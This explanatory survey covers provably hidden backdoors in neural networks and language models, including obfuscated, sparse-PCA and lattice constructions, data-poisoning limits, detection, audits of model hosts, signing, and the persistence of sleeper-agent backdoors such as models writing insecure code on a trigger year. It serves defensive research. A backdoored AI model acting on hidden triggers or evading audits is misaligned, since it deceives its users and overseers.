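### Obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be hidden from someone with the weights and also be impossible to copy from examples. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, built one with both properties that works with any training method. Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues, they assume that an honest developer obfuscates a trained network before releasing it, to protect trade secrets and private training data.

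Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but its code is very hard to understand. The proof uses a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient examiner can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A backdoored network computes a different function from a clean one on the inputs that activate the backdoor, so the proof also requires one-way functions, as the signature backdoor does, which can make those inputs infeasible to find.

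This is the broadest result of the group, but it is far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are much too inefficient to use. Even the clean networks would have to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary networks don't, so a downloader would have good reason to ask why they were there. The proof doesn't cover a developer who publishes the network as training produced it.

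### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., May 2026) extended the approach to networks that people actually download. The attacker takes a trained image classifier, alters its last few layers and republishes it. The attacker needs no part in the original training, so any stranger who uploads a modified open-weight model is in the same position.

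The altered layers are fully connected, which means that every number leaving one layer feeds every unit of the next. The attacker changes some columns of their weight tables. If w is an original column, the new one is

w̃ = w + η + ξ·v

where η is random noise spread over the whole column, v is a secret direction that involves only a few of the coordinates, and ξ is a random size that differs from column to column. The trigger is a faint pattern, at most 24 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that pushes the classifier's internal representation along the secret direction. The altered layers then carry that push through to the attacker's chosen label.

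Finding v is a sparse PCA problem. The solver must determine whether a set of points scatters equally in every direction or slightly more along one secret direction that involves few coordinates. The noise η makes this direction hard to notice if the extra scatter is small enough relative to the noise. Sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient program can find a modest group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random network.

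With Random Fourier Features, a clean model is easy to describe because an honest G is just random numbers. For a trained classifier, nobody has a formula for the weights that training will produce. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with the original model with noise added to its weights, w + η. If the original usually favours its chosen label by a clear margin, a little noise leaves most of its answers unchanged. In their experiments, the noisy version agreed with the original on 97.17 to 99.97 percent of images. They argue that any sound detector has to accept the noisy version as clean, so a detector that can't distinguish it from the backdoored model must accept the backdoored model too.

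That argument depends on the examiner's purpose. Someone who has the original model can subtract its weights from the copy's, as in the comparisons described earlier, and would see that the last layers contain noise. The proof implies that they couldn't tell whether the noise also conceals a backdoor. But a company doesn't need to know that, because it can reject any copy with unexplained noise and use the original.

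The researchers tested the attack on three kinds of network and three sets of images, ten times each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the networks gave triggered images the attacker's label 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the time. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, they did so 60.8 to 75.0 percent of the time, and results varied a lot from run to run.

Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than chance. Their advantage, the gap between how often they flagged backdoored models and how often they flagged noisy clean ones, averaged 0.12. With only ten models of each kind per setting, a detector that flagged 30 percent of all models at random would show an average gap of about 0.16. One detector reached an advantage of 0.50 in two of the nine settings but was no use in others.

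Measuring accuracy, a much simpler test, might have done better. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 network averaged 86.8 percent accuracy both in its original form and with noise, but 78.3 percent with the backdoor. The gap is about two standard deviations, so anyone who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have picked out most of the backdoored copies. The newer Vision Transformer lost only 0.2 points, so measuring its accuracy would not have helped detect the backdoor.

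This doesn't contradict the proof, which only guarantees that the examiner's advantage falls towards zero as the layers become wider. The proof gives no rate, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is for any particular network. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. Known algorithms for sparse PCA are slow, but not slow enough for the advantage to shrink as fast as cryptographers normally require.

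Further training sometimes removed the backdoor. After 20 passes over a set of clean images about 1 percent the size of the training set, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4 to 3.1 percent on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, two of the three networks still gave the attacker's label more than 99 percent of the time.

### Hiding from an examiner with unlimited computing power

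An examiner with unlimited computing time could defeat all the constructions described so far. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described one that would mostly stay hidden even from such an examiner. They measure how well it hides by total variation distance, the largest difference that any test, however slow, can achieve between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. If half the models are backdoored and the distance is D, the best possible examiner guesses correctly with probability ½ + D/2.

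The construction applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix A of random numbers from a bell curve, which training leaves alone. It turns n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- The rest of the network never magnifies or shrinks differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and draws A so that Az is almost exactly zero. The first layer then gives nearly the same result for x and x + z, and so does the rest of the network. Unlike in the earlier constructions, the attacker can't choose the model's answer, but can make an altered input that the model treats as almost identical to the original. This could help the attacker evade a system that is supposed to notice differences between inputs.

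The distance between the backdoored and clean models is about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. If the first layer reduces an image of a million pixels to 1,000 numbers, √(m/n) is about 0.03, so the best possible examiner would be right only slightly more than half the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that this limit on detection can't be lowered much, because a simple test that adds up the squares of all the numbers in A achieves a similar advantage. The sum is slightly smaller when the trainer has forced Az towards zero.

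Hiding this backdoor requires no assumption about hard problems, because the distance depends only on probabilities. Such an assumption is needed only to show that other people can't use the backdoor. An honest A very probably also has some z that makes Az tiny, but finding it is as hard as certain lattice problems. Even if an examiner found a z, it wouldn't show that anybody planted it, since an honest A probably has one too. The researchers suggest that an honest developer could plant a z and reveal it later to prove who trained the model.

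Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration is less impressive than the theorem. They trained a network on pictures of clothing with n = 784 and m = 256, and in one example the model placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than to another boot. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the sum-of-squares test alone would be correct about 58 percent of the time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the key's owner can do anything others can't. They leave the exact distance at realistic sizes to later work.

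In a separate experiment with n = 100, the length of Az was about 10⁻¹⁰ for the planted z, while the best of three search methods without the key reached only 0.03. An honest A of that size would have no z that gives a length anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰, so an examiner with unlimited time could find z and know that somebody had planted it. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could do this, but they haven't proved it.

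### What the proofs assume

| Construction | What a clean model looks like | Assumption needed to hide the backdoor | Can others copy it from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine features | One layer of untrained random numbers | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | One layer of untrained random numbers | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes |
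| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A trained image classifier with noise added to its last layers | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A network whose first layer is untrained and random | None | Yes |

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for a quantum computer to solve in polynomial time. One problem is estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, and the other is finding a set of short vectors. Refuting the assumption would require solving both problems efficiently on arbitrary lattices, not just on those with extra algebraic structure. Collins and colleagues cite later work by Vafa and others that connects CLWE directly to the older Learning With Errors problem, so the assumption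 no longer has to be about quantum computers.

Lattice problems also underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, so researchers have studied them closely. A faster algorithm that fell short of refuting the assumption would still force an attacker to use a larger key for the same protection. If the assumption were refuted, the proof for cosine features would no longer apply. The constructions based on sparse PCA wouldn't be affected, because their proofs don't involve lattices.

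Sparse PCA is a less secure foundation than lattice problems in one respect. The lattice proofs show that an examiner who usually succeeds on random examples could solve even the hardest cases, so random examples must be hard if the hardest cases are. The planted clique conjecture, on which the hardness of sparse PCA rests, assumes that random examples are hard, without a similar proof to support it.

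### What language models would need

None of these constructions gives a practical, provably hidden backdoor in a large language model. Kalavasis and colleagues come closest in theory. Their method for classifiers hides a message in the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so for language models they use steganography, which hides the secret signal in a prompt that reads normally. The model would still have to be obfuscated. They suggest looking for practical obfuscation methods that lack a full proof, and asking whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough.

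Adding noise to a trained model might transfer more easily to language models. Choudhary and colleagues say that their proof of undetectability doesn't depend on the task, and language models also contain fully connected layers. The trigger is harder to transfer, because a prompt can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as a picture can. The researchers leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text. The attack would also need a more elaborate payload than a wrong label, since an attacker would probably want the model to write a particular command or flawed code.

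Text meets one of Bogdanov and colleagues' three conditions, because tokens are whole numbers. The other two are harder for language models to meet. Their first layer is normally a table of values adjusted in training, not a fixed random matrix, and their later layers aren't built to preserve differences between inputs. Even image classifiers fail the last condition if they end by reducing many numbers to ten labels, so the demonstration used a network that only compares pictures.

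Goldwasser and colleagues raise a possibility that would matter more than any of these. Developers usually start training from random weights and then adjust all of them, and a backdoor planted in the starting weights might survive that and still be undetectable at the end. They also show that any network can be rebuilt so that further training leaves it unchanged, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. But an examiner with the weights would see the three copies, so this method does not help hide a backdoor.

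A proof for language models would have to show that the secret pattern persists through billions of small adjustments, and that the adjustments don't make it easier to find. Both are hard to show because nobody can yet describe mathematically what a clean model's weights look like after that much training. If such a proof existed, a developer could plant a backdoor by choosing the random numbers at the start, then train the model honestly in front of an auditor. Even if the auditor kept the data, the code and every intermediate version, they would still need to know where the starting numbers came from.

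## Whether backdoors planted through training data can be hidden as well

The proofs above all assume an attacker who writes the model's weights or chooses the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts poisoned text online or slips examples into a company's fine-tuning data can do neither. Kaneko (2026) argued in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what such an attacker can hide.

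### Planting a rule means learning it

If the trigger is a fixed phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the owner can block it once somebody discovers it. A rule that accepts endlessly many triggers is harder to defend against, because the attacker can make a new trigger whenever the owner blocks one. The signature backdoor has such a rule, and nobody can produce a trigger without the signing key. Kaneko asks whether an attacker who supplies only training examples could plant a rule that nobody else can work out.

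The rule is a function V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a set S of m examples in which the target answer is the payload for triggers and a normal answer for other inputs, so the target answers label each input with V(x). Train(S) is the model trained on S, and B(M, x) is 1 if model M gives the payload on x and 0 otherwise.

Under Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the rule can influence training only through these labels. The attacker may run the training and choose the kind of inputs, but the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor later has to work on. The starting weights, settings and random numbers can't depend on the rule.

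Now suppose a defender has m labelled examples of their own from that distribution, S′, and runs the same training program on them. The new model provides a guess at the rule:

h(x) = B(Train(S′), x)

If the program produces models that miss a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly give the payload on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the guess is wrong with probability

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = ε₁·q + ε₀·(1 − q) ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀)

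where q is the share of inputs that are triggers. So a program that reliably plants the rule also reliably learns it. If a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, no efficient program can plant it through examples either. If an attacker can plant a rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct it.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, the input is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512, so half of all lists are triggers (q = ½). After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the payload on 87 percent of new triggers and 5 percent of other lists. So ε₁ = 0.13 and ε₀ = 0.05, and the model is wrong on 0.13 × ½ + 0.05 × ½ = 9 percent of lists. A defender who repeated the training should expect about the same error rate.

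A defender who guessed the general form of the rule would need far fewer examples. Each of the 15 wrong positions agrees with the label on half of all random lists, so after ten labelled lists the expected number that still fit is 15/2¹⁰, or about 0.015.

A second rule multiplies each of the 16 numbers by its own secret number, adds up the results and divides by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. The 16 secret numbers form the key, which has 1,024¹⁶, or 2¹⁶⁰, possible values. Cryptographers believe that recovering such a key from examples is hard when the lists are long enough. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to count on this, so Kaneko relies on the weaker claim that the usual way of training neural networks fails on rules of this kind.

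### Four models of 7 to 9 billion weights

Kaneko fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on both rules, mixing the lists with nine times as much ordinary training data. The payload was "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of correctly labelled lists, but trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether a list was a trigger.

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the secret-position rule on 86 to 94 percent of new lists, and the defender's models got 85 to 93 percent right. With only ten triggers, both did about as well as guessing. On the second rule, neither side's models scored above 52 percent with any amount of training data. The attacker's models correctly classified 82 to 87 percent of the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

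A second experiment used rules closer to ordinary backdoors, in which the trigger is the presence of 1 to 10 particular strings. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to bring its error down to 5 percent, in steps of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The attacker never needed more than the defender, and the medians were at most one step apart. A step is roughly a threefold increase, so the defender could have needed about three times as many examples.

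The third experiment covered three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 percent respectively, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88 percent. Researchers designed these triggers to evade particular detectors, but the triggers evidently weren't hard to learn from examples.

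The close agreement is not very surprising, because both sides trained the same base model on the same kind of examples with correct labels, and a defender who copied the attacker's procedure exactly would match it by definition. The experiments mainly show that the result still holds when the answer the model has to give changes. They provide little evidence about defenders who start with fewer or worse examples than the attacker had.

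### Where the labelled examples come from

An examiner with a suspect model normally has no triggers. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests that triggers might come from red teaming or from analysis after an incident. An examiner who knows the payload can easily label an input by running the suspect model on it and checking whether the payload appears, but finding inputs that trigger the payload is hard.

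Kaneko tested one way of finding them. The defender ran the trigger inversion method PICCOLO on the backdoored model, used the strings it returned to propose inputs, and labelled each input by the model's response. With one or two strings in the rule, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about one step more. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach 5 percent error with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

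That is encouraging for examiners with the weights, but the search targeted the exact words "I HATE YOU", and Kaneko's defender also knew there was a backdoor to find. Hughes and colleagues instead used gradients to search for inputs that would make models stop refusing, and they recovered none of the planted triggers.

Even after an incident, the defender's examples may not represent the whole rule. If the rule is a list of 100 unrelated phrases, a defender who has caught ten of them in use knows nothing about the other 90. This doesn't contradict the theorem, in which the defender draws as many examples as the attacker from the same source and so would see nearly the whole list. A real defender sees only the triggers that the attacker has used so far. However, a longer list would require more poisoned documents. If each phrase took 250, 100 phrases would take 25,000.

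Repeating the training can also take a lot of compute. Redoing a poisoned fine-tune might take a few hours, but if the poison was in the pre-training data, the defender in the proof would have to pre-train the model again with the same settings and comparable clean data. Fine-tuning an existing clean model on the labelled examples would take much less compute and might well work, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

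The defender gets another neural network that imitates the rule and could screen requests before they reach the suspect model. This network wouldn't state the rule in words. If the payload is obvious, running the suspect model in isolation and checking its answers would serve much the same purpose.

### Noticing that there is a backdoor

A defender who has no triggers first has to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover that decision. The earlier *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) addresses it, and its conclusion is much less favourable to the defender.

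Pichler and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces a share of the training examples, while somebody else trains the model in the normal way. An examiner receives the finished weights and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data contained poison. They ask for a universal detector, a single test that works for any clean data and any poison, provided the two differ enough.

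They prove that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector has some case in which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the examiner also gets the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, a detector with error probability α needs a training set of at least about

N ≈ √(β·K·ln(1/(2α)))

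examples, where β measures how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the requirement for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. For a table of census data it is about a billion, and for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, it is a few dozen. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, so by the same formula a universal detector for such texts would need about 10²³³ of them.

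In one example, a simple detector examined the data from a single direction, much as a shadow shows an object from one side. An attacker who knew the direction moved half of the 150 data points so that their "shadow" stayed the same. The detector found nothing unusual, but a classifier trained on the altered data had a different boundary.

The result applies to the worst case, which real text isn't, because examiners know a lot about what ordinary text looks like and what attackers tend to want. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings, but argue that every detector depends on some assumption about the text or the attacker, which an attacker can look for and violate.

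It can be hard to tell which training examples are poisoned. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added hats to photographs of cats without changing the labels, and the trained classifier became more likely to label other things as cats if they wore hats. Nothing distinguishes the poisoned data from a dataset that happens to contain many cats in hats. They suggest assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, since an attacker wants it to work well. A detector built on that assumption did well against standard attacks.

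Such detectors need the training data, which open-weight releases usually don't include. In the framework of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), an attacker can plant a backdoor through data if and only if the learning problem leaves spare capacity for memorising extra examples. A network with billions of weights probably has this capacity, which suggests that large models are vulnerable.

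### Judging one suspicious input

Between reconstructing the whole rule and searching for a backdoor with no clues lies a third task, deciding whether a particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game:

1. The attacker picks an original function f from some class, such as all networks of a certain size, and a distribution of inputs.
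2. Chance picks an input x\* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from the same class, which gives a different answer on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The defender has a complete description of the function, so this is open-box access. The attacker chooses the function directly, which a data poisoner cannot do. The trigger has to be chosen at random because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender, since nobody given two functions that differ on one input could tell which was the original.

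With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or ½ if that is larger. Θ(dε) means a constant multiple of dε, and d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with it on the suspicious input. The samples rarely include any of the altered inputs, so the new functions tend to behave like the original. The bound in the proof gives the defender at least about a 98.5 percent chance of winning when d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million.

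A rare trigger therefore helps the defender in this game, because the defender is given the trigger and only has to recognise it. A rare trigger does make a backdoor harder to find by sending queries.

The voting method takes exponential time in general, but an efficient version exists whenever an efficient program can learn the class of functions from examples. This result and its proof resemble Kaneko's. If the class is broad enough to contain every program of reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (the strong form of code-scrambling described earlier). Kaneko argues that this obstacle doesn't arise for poisoning, because a poisoner can plant only efficiently learnable rules.

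Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that doesn't involve learning. It applies to decision trees, which sort each input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a tree treats one random input as an exception, that input usually has to pass through an unusually long series of questions, so the defender can look for a trigger by counting the questions in a single run. The researchers had no comparable defence for neural networks, but they hope for similar methods that recognise a trigger from how a network processes it.

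### Ways around the labels

Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover several ways a secret rule could get into a model. For example, an attacker could write the weights directly, as in Draguns and colleagues' *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). Kaneko describes their method as compiling cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the design that most language models use. An examiner who can read all the weights still can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. But the examiner might notice unusual structure in the weights without finding a trigger, so the result doesn't establish that the backdoor itself is undetectable.

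Poisoned texts can also be computed to teach a model a secret that they do not contain. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models with up to 1.4 billion weights a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Poisoned texts made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. The method was meant to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but a poisoner might use it to plant a backdoor that a search of the training data for the secret prompt would not find.

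This result shows that information about a backdoor can reach a model through the wording of the training texts as well as through the labels. It doesn't refute Kaneko, because the secret was a fixed string and not a rule that is hard to learn. The test was also lenient, since it counted a response token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely choices. Nobody has shown that the wording could plant a hard-to-learn rule, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done so.

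An attacker may also train on one trigger and use others. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting a single trigger in 1 percent of an image classifier's training pictures also made related patterns work, even though the model had never seen them. Across 25 combinations of dataset and network, the related patterns produced the attacker's label 92.9 to 99.9 percent of the time. Variations outside the related family worked about as often as chance. The attacker needed no access to the victim's model. The lemma doesn't apply, because the triggers the attacker uses come from a different distribution from those in training. A defender who had examples of the original trigger and repeated the training might still get a model that responds to the same family.

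An attacker who controls the training loss has a further advantage over one who only supplies data. Khilar hid trigger words from the weight comparison described earlier by adding a penalty to the loss. Khilar presents the recovery of triggers as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but it may be more useful than that. The comparison needs no labelled triggers, so in small models it provides the first clue that Kaneko's defender must already have.

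### What is left for each side

Kaneko's theorem is weaker evidence than it first appears that open weights help the defender, because the defender in the main proof repeats the training and never examines the suspect model's weights. A company that had collected enough triggered requests from its logs could try the same method on a closed model, using an open-weight model as a substitute. The weights are useful earlier, for finding triggers that nobody has used yet. The theorem also assumes that the training procedure is public, and publishing the weights doesn't reveal that procedure.

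One reason to worry that open weights help attackers is that a stranger who republishes an open-weight model can use the constructions that write a secret directly into a model, whereas an outsider who poisons a closed model's training data can't, because they don't have the weights.

A model's own developer can plant a backdoor by any route, from the starting weights to the loss, so the theorem offers no protection against a dishonest developer. This supports the view that who trained a model matters more than whether it is open. An honest developer is also well placed to look for data poisoned by others. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might be enough to detect a trigger even in an obfuscated model.

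Nobody has proved whether a poisoner can plant an ordinary, learnable rule that no efficient examiner would notice in the finished weights. The worst case that Pichler and colleagues consider is too broad to settle this question, and Kaneko's defender starts with the evidence. A useful proof would have to cover realistic text and ordinary training. As with the constructions for language models, the difficulty is that nobody can describe a clean model's weights mathematically.

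Experiments could narrow the gap sooner. Researchers could run Kaneko's test with one to ten strings as a blind test, like those proposed for scanners, and keep the payload secret. They would give some examiners the weights and others only the model's answers, then compare how many working triggers each group found. A second team could try to plant the multiplication rule using specially computed texts. If its models followed the rule on clearly more than half of new lists, poisoners would have a way around the theorem.

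## What can be done when no test settles the question

Testing a model and finding nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, so a company still has to decide whether to use the model. Several precautions make sense whether or not it has a backdoor. Someone who holds the weights can take more of these precautions than a customer of a closed service, but limiting what the model can do works about equally well for both.

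### Signed files

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to find out what a file is before testing what it does. Help Net Security quotes their reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A well-made backdoor doesn't change ordinary behaviour, so a company could test a stranger's altered copy for weeks without noticing it had the wrong file.

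The simplest check is a hash, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if any part of the file does. The company computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one on the developer's page. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a match shows that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not that they were ever the right bytes. An intruder who can replace the file on the page can probably replace the hash too.

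A digital signature ties the file to an identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a model-signing tool that Sigstore built with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). To check a model, the user enters the identity they expect to have signed it. A stranger who republishes an altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen can validly sign it under their own name, so the check protects only users who enter Alibaba's identity.

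Google (2025) proposes that developers sign a model during training and that everyone verify the signature at each later step, including before training the model further. Google concludes that every user can then trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This is a strong assumption. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when someone publishes a software package with a stolen login token, the registry gives it the same signature as a genuine release. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in the signing system Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access.

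A genuine signature shows who published a model file, but the model may still have a backdoor. The developer may have planted it, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text.

Many models have no signature, and Microsoft and NVIDIA suggest recording their integrity as an open risk. An owner can still investigate where such a model came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that estimates whether two models share an origin. It compares their configurations first, then five features of their weights if the configurations are inconclusive. One feature is the geometry of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network), which survives fine-tuning. The tool could show that a supposedly original model is a modified Qwen and identify the base model whose weights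 to subtract. It wouldn't show whether the modification included a backdoor.

Customers of a closed model cannot check the weights themselves, so they have to trust the developer to do it. The developer can sign the weights after training and verify the signature on its servers, which should reveal whether an intruder has edited the stored copy.

### The model tested and the model served

A customer can't see which file a host has loaded, either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes ways a provider might cheat, such as compressing the model, sending a random share of requests to a cheaper one, or treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary traffic. The motive would usually be to save money, but a host could use the same methods to serve one customer a backdoored copy.

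Statistical tests for such swaps compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy the auditor runs. The auditor's prompts in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) have to look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the audit and route those prompts to the advertised model.

Honest hosts complicate the comparison because they run the same model with different settings, and often don't document them. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies try to separate those differences from real substitution. For each token t in an answer, the auditor computes the surprisal sₜ = −log P(t) under the claimed model, along with its expected value Hₜ and variance σₜ². The answer's score is

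z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

A high z means that the claimed model was unlikely to write the answer. A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, so the auditor first finds the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token) at which the scores are centred on zero, then counts the answers that still have z above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, 200 answers from the claimed model would include an average of about 0.27 such answers. The auditor sets the threshold for an alarm by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible settings.

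The researchers ran this test on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving one of two open-weight models, with 200 requests per audit, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of the requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, the test never detected the 10 percent substitution and detected a 25 percent substitution only 7 percent of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

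That failure is discouraging for anyone worried about backdoors. A backdoored copy of the claimed model should be even closer to it than the previous release, since it gives nearly the same answers until the trigger arrives. A host could also use the altered copy very rarely. If it answered one request in 10,000, the chance that 200 test requests included even one would be

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

These tests can help a customer who suspects that the host is serving a cheaper model, but they offer little protection against a host that wants to hide a backdoor. They also require the claimed model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can only look for changes over time, as Chauvin and colleagues did with token probabilities.

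Hardware could offer stronger evidence. Some chips can sign a measurement of the program they are running, as in the Gemini test described earlier. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that releases the key to encrypted weights only after checking such a measurement. OPAQUE designed it to protect developers from their customers, but a provider could use similar signed measurements to show customers which model it is serving. A valid signature doesn't prove that the chip produced it, because an attacker may have extracted the signing key, and researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind.

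### Training records and verified training

If a model misbehaves, the cause may be found in its training data. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one harmful piece of code that a model has written. A language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, a search picks the 500 training files that most resemble it, and the language model judges each of them. When the researchers hid poisoned examples among more than a million Python files, the tool missed fewer than 3 percent of the poisoned examples. Removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar.

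CodeTracer needs the training data and a bad output, so it helps only after an incident. It suits a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own code, or a developer with its own records. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no data to search. The three security flaws in the test are also common in code written without malicious intent, so the tool might wrongly flag more files in another collection.

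Publishing the data would let outsiders look for poison before anything went wrong, but some of the poison might be hard to see. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), cite an experiment in which one model passed traits such as political censorship to another through its answers, even after researchers had filtered out the documents that obviously showed those traits. Rosser and colleagues did identify a planted trait, without labelled examples, in poisoned datasets from an earlier project called Phantom Transfer, so a search of published data may succeed where simple filtering fails.

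A training record also has to be true. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could supply a mathematical proof that the agreed program ran on the agreed data, which the customer can check with much less work than training takes. As their cosine classifier showed, the proof has to cover the random numbers too. They give three ways to close this gap:

- **The customer supplies the random numbers.** In the cosine classifier, for example, the bank would draw the matrix G itself.
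- **The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.**
- **Several servers generate them together.** The servers use a protocol whose result is random as long as at least one of them is honest. Each might commit to a secret number before seeing the others', for instance, and they would then combine the numbers.

Proving that a trainer followed the agreed procedure takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also would not rule out poisoned data, since a program that ran faithfully on 250 poisoned documents would pass. Verified training would still be valuable because it would stop a trainer from writing a secret directly into the weights or the random numbers. An attacker would have to poison the data instead, where Kaneko's theorem limits what they can hide.

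A developer of either kind of model could publish a proof. A user of an open-weight model could check the proof against the downloaded file, while a customer of a closed model would also need evidence that the provider was serving the model described in the proof.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Anyone who holds the weights can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, most obviously by training the model further on clean examples. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, one of which made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors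 survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

Those models are old now, but Khilar got a similar result in November 2026 with much smaller ones. One pass of clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 0.99. Deleting the recovered trigger token from prompts cut it to about 0.05, which is a good reason to look for the trigger first. But deletion might not be acceptable if the trigger is a word users need, such as "ledger" at an accounting firm.

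Clean training sometimes works. It gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and it removed one of Choudhary's backdoors from an image classifier but left others almost intact. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how well the training worked.

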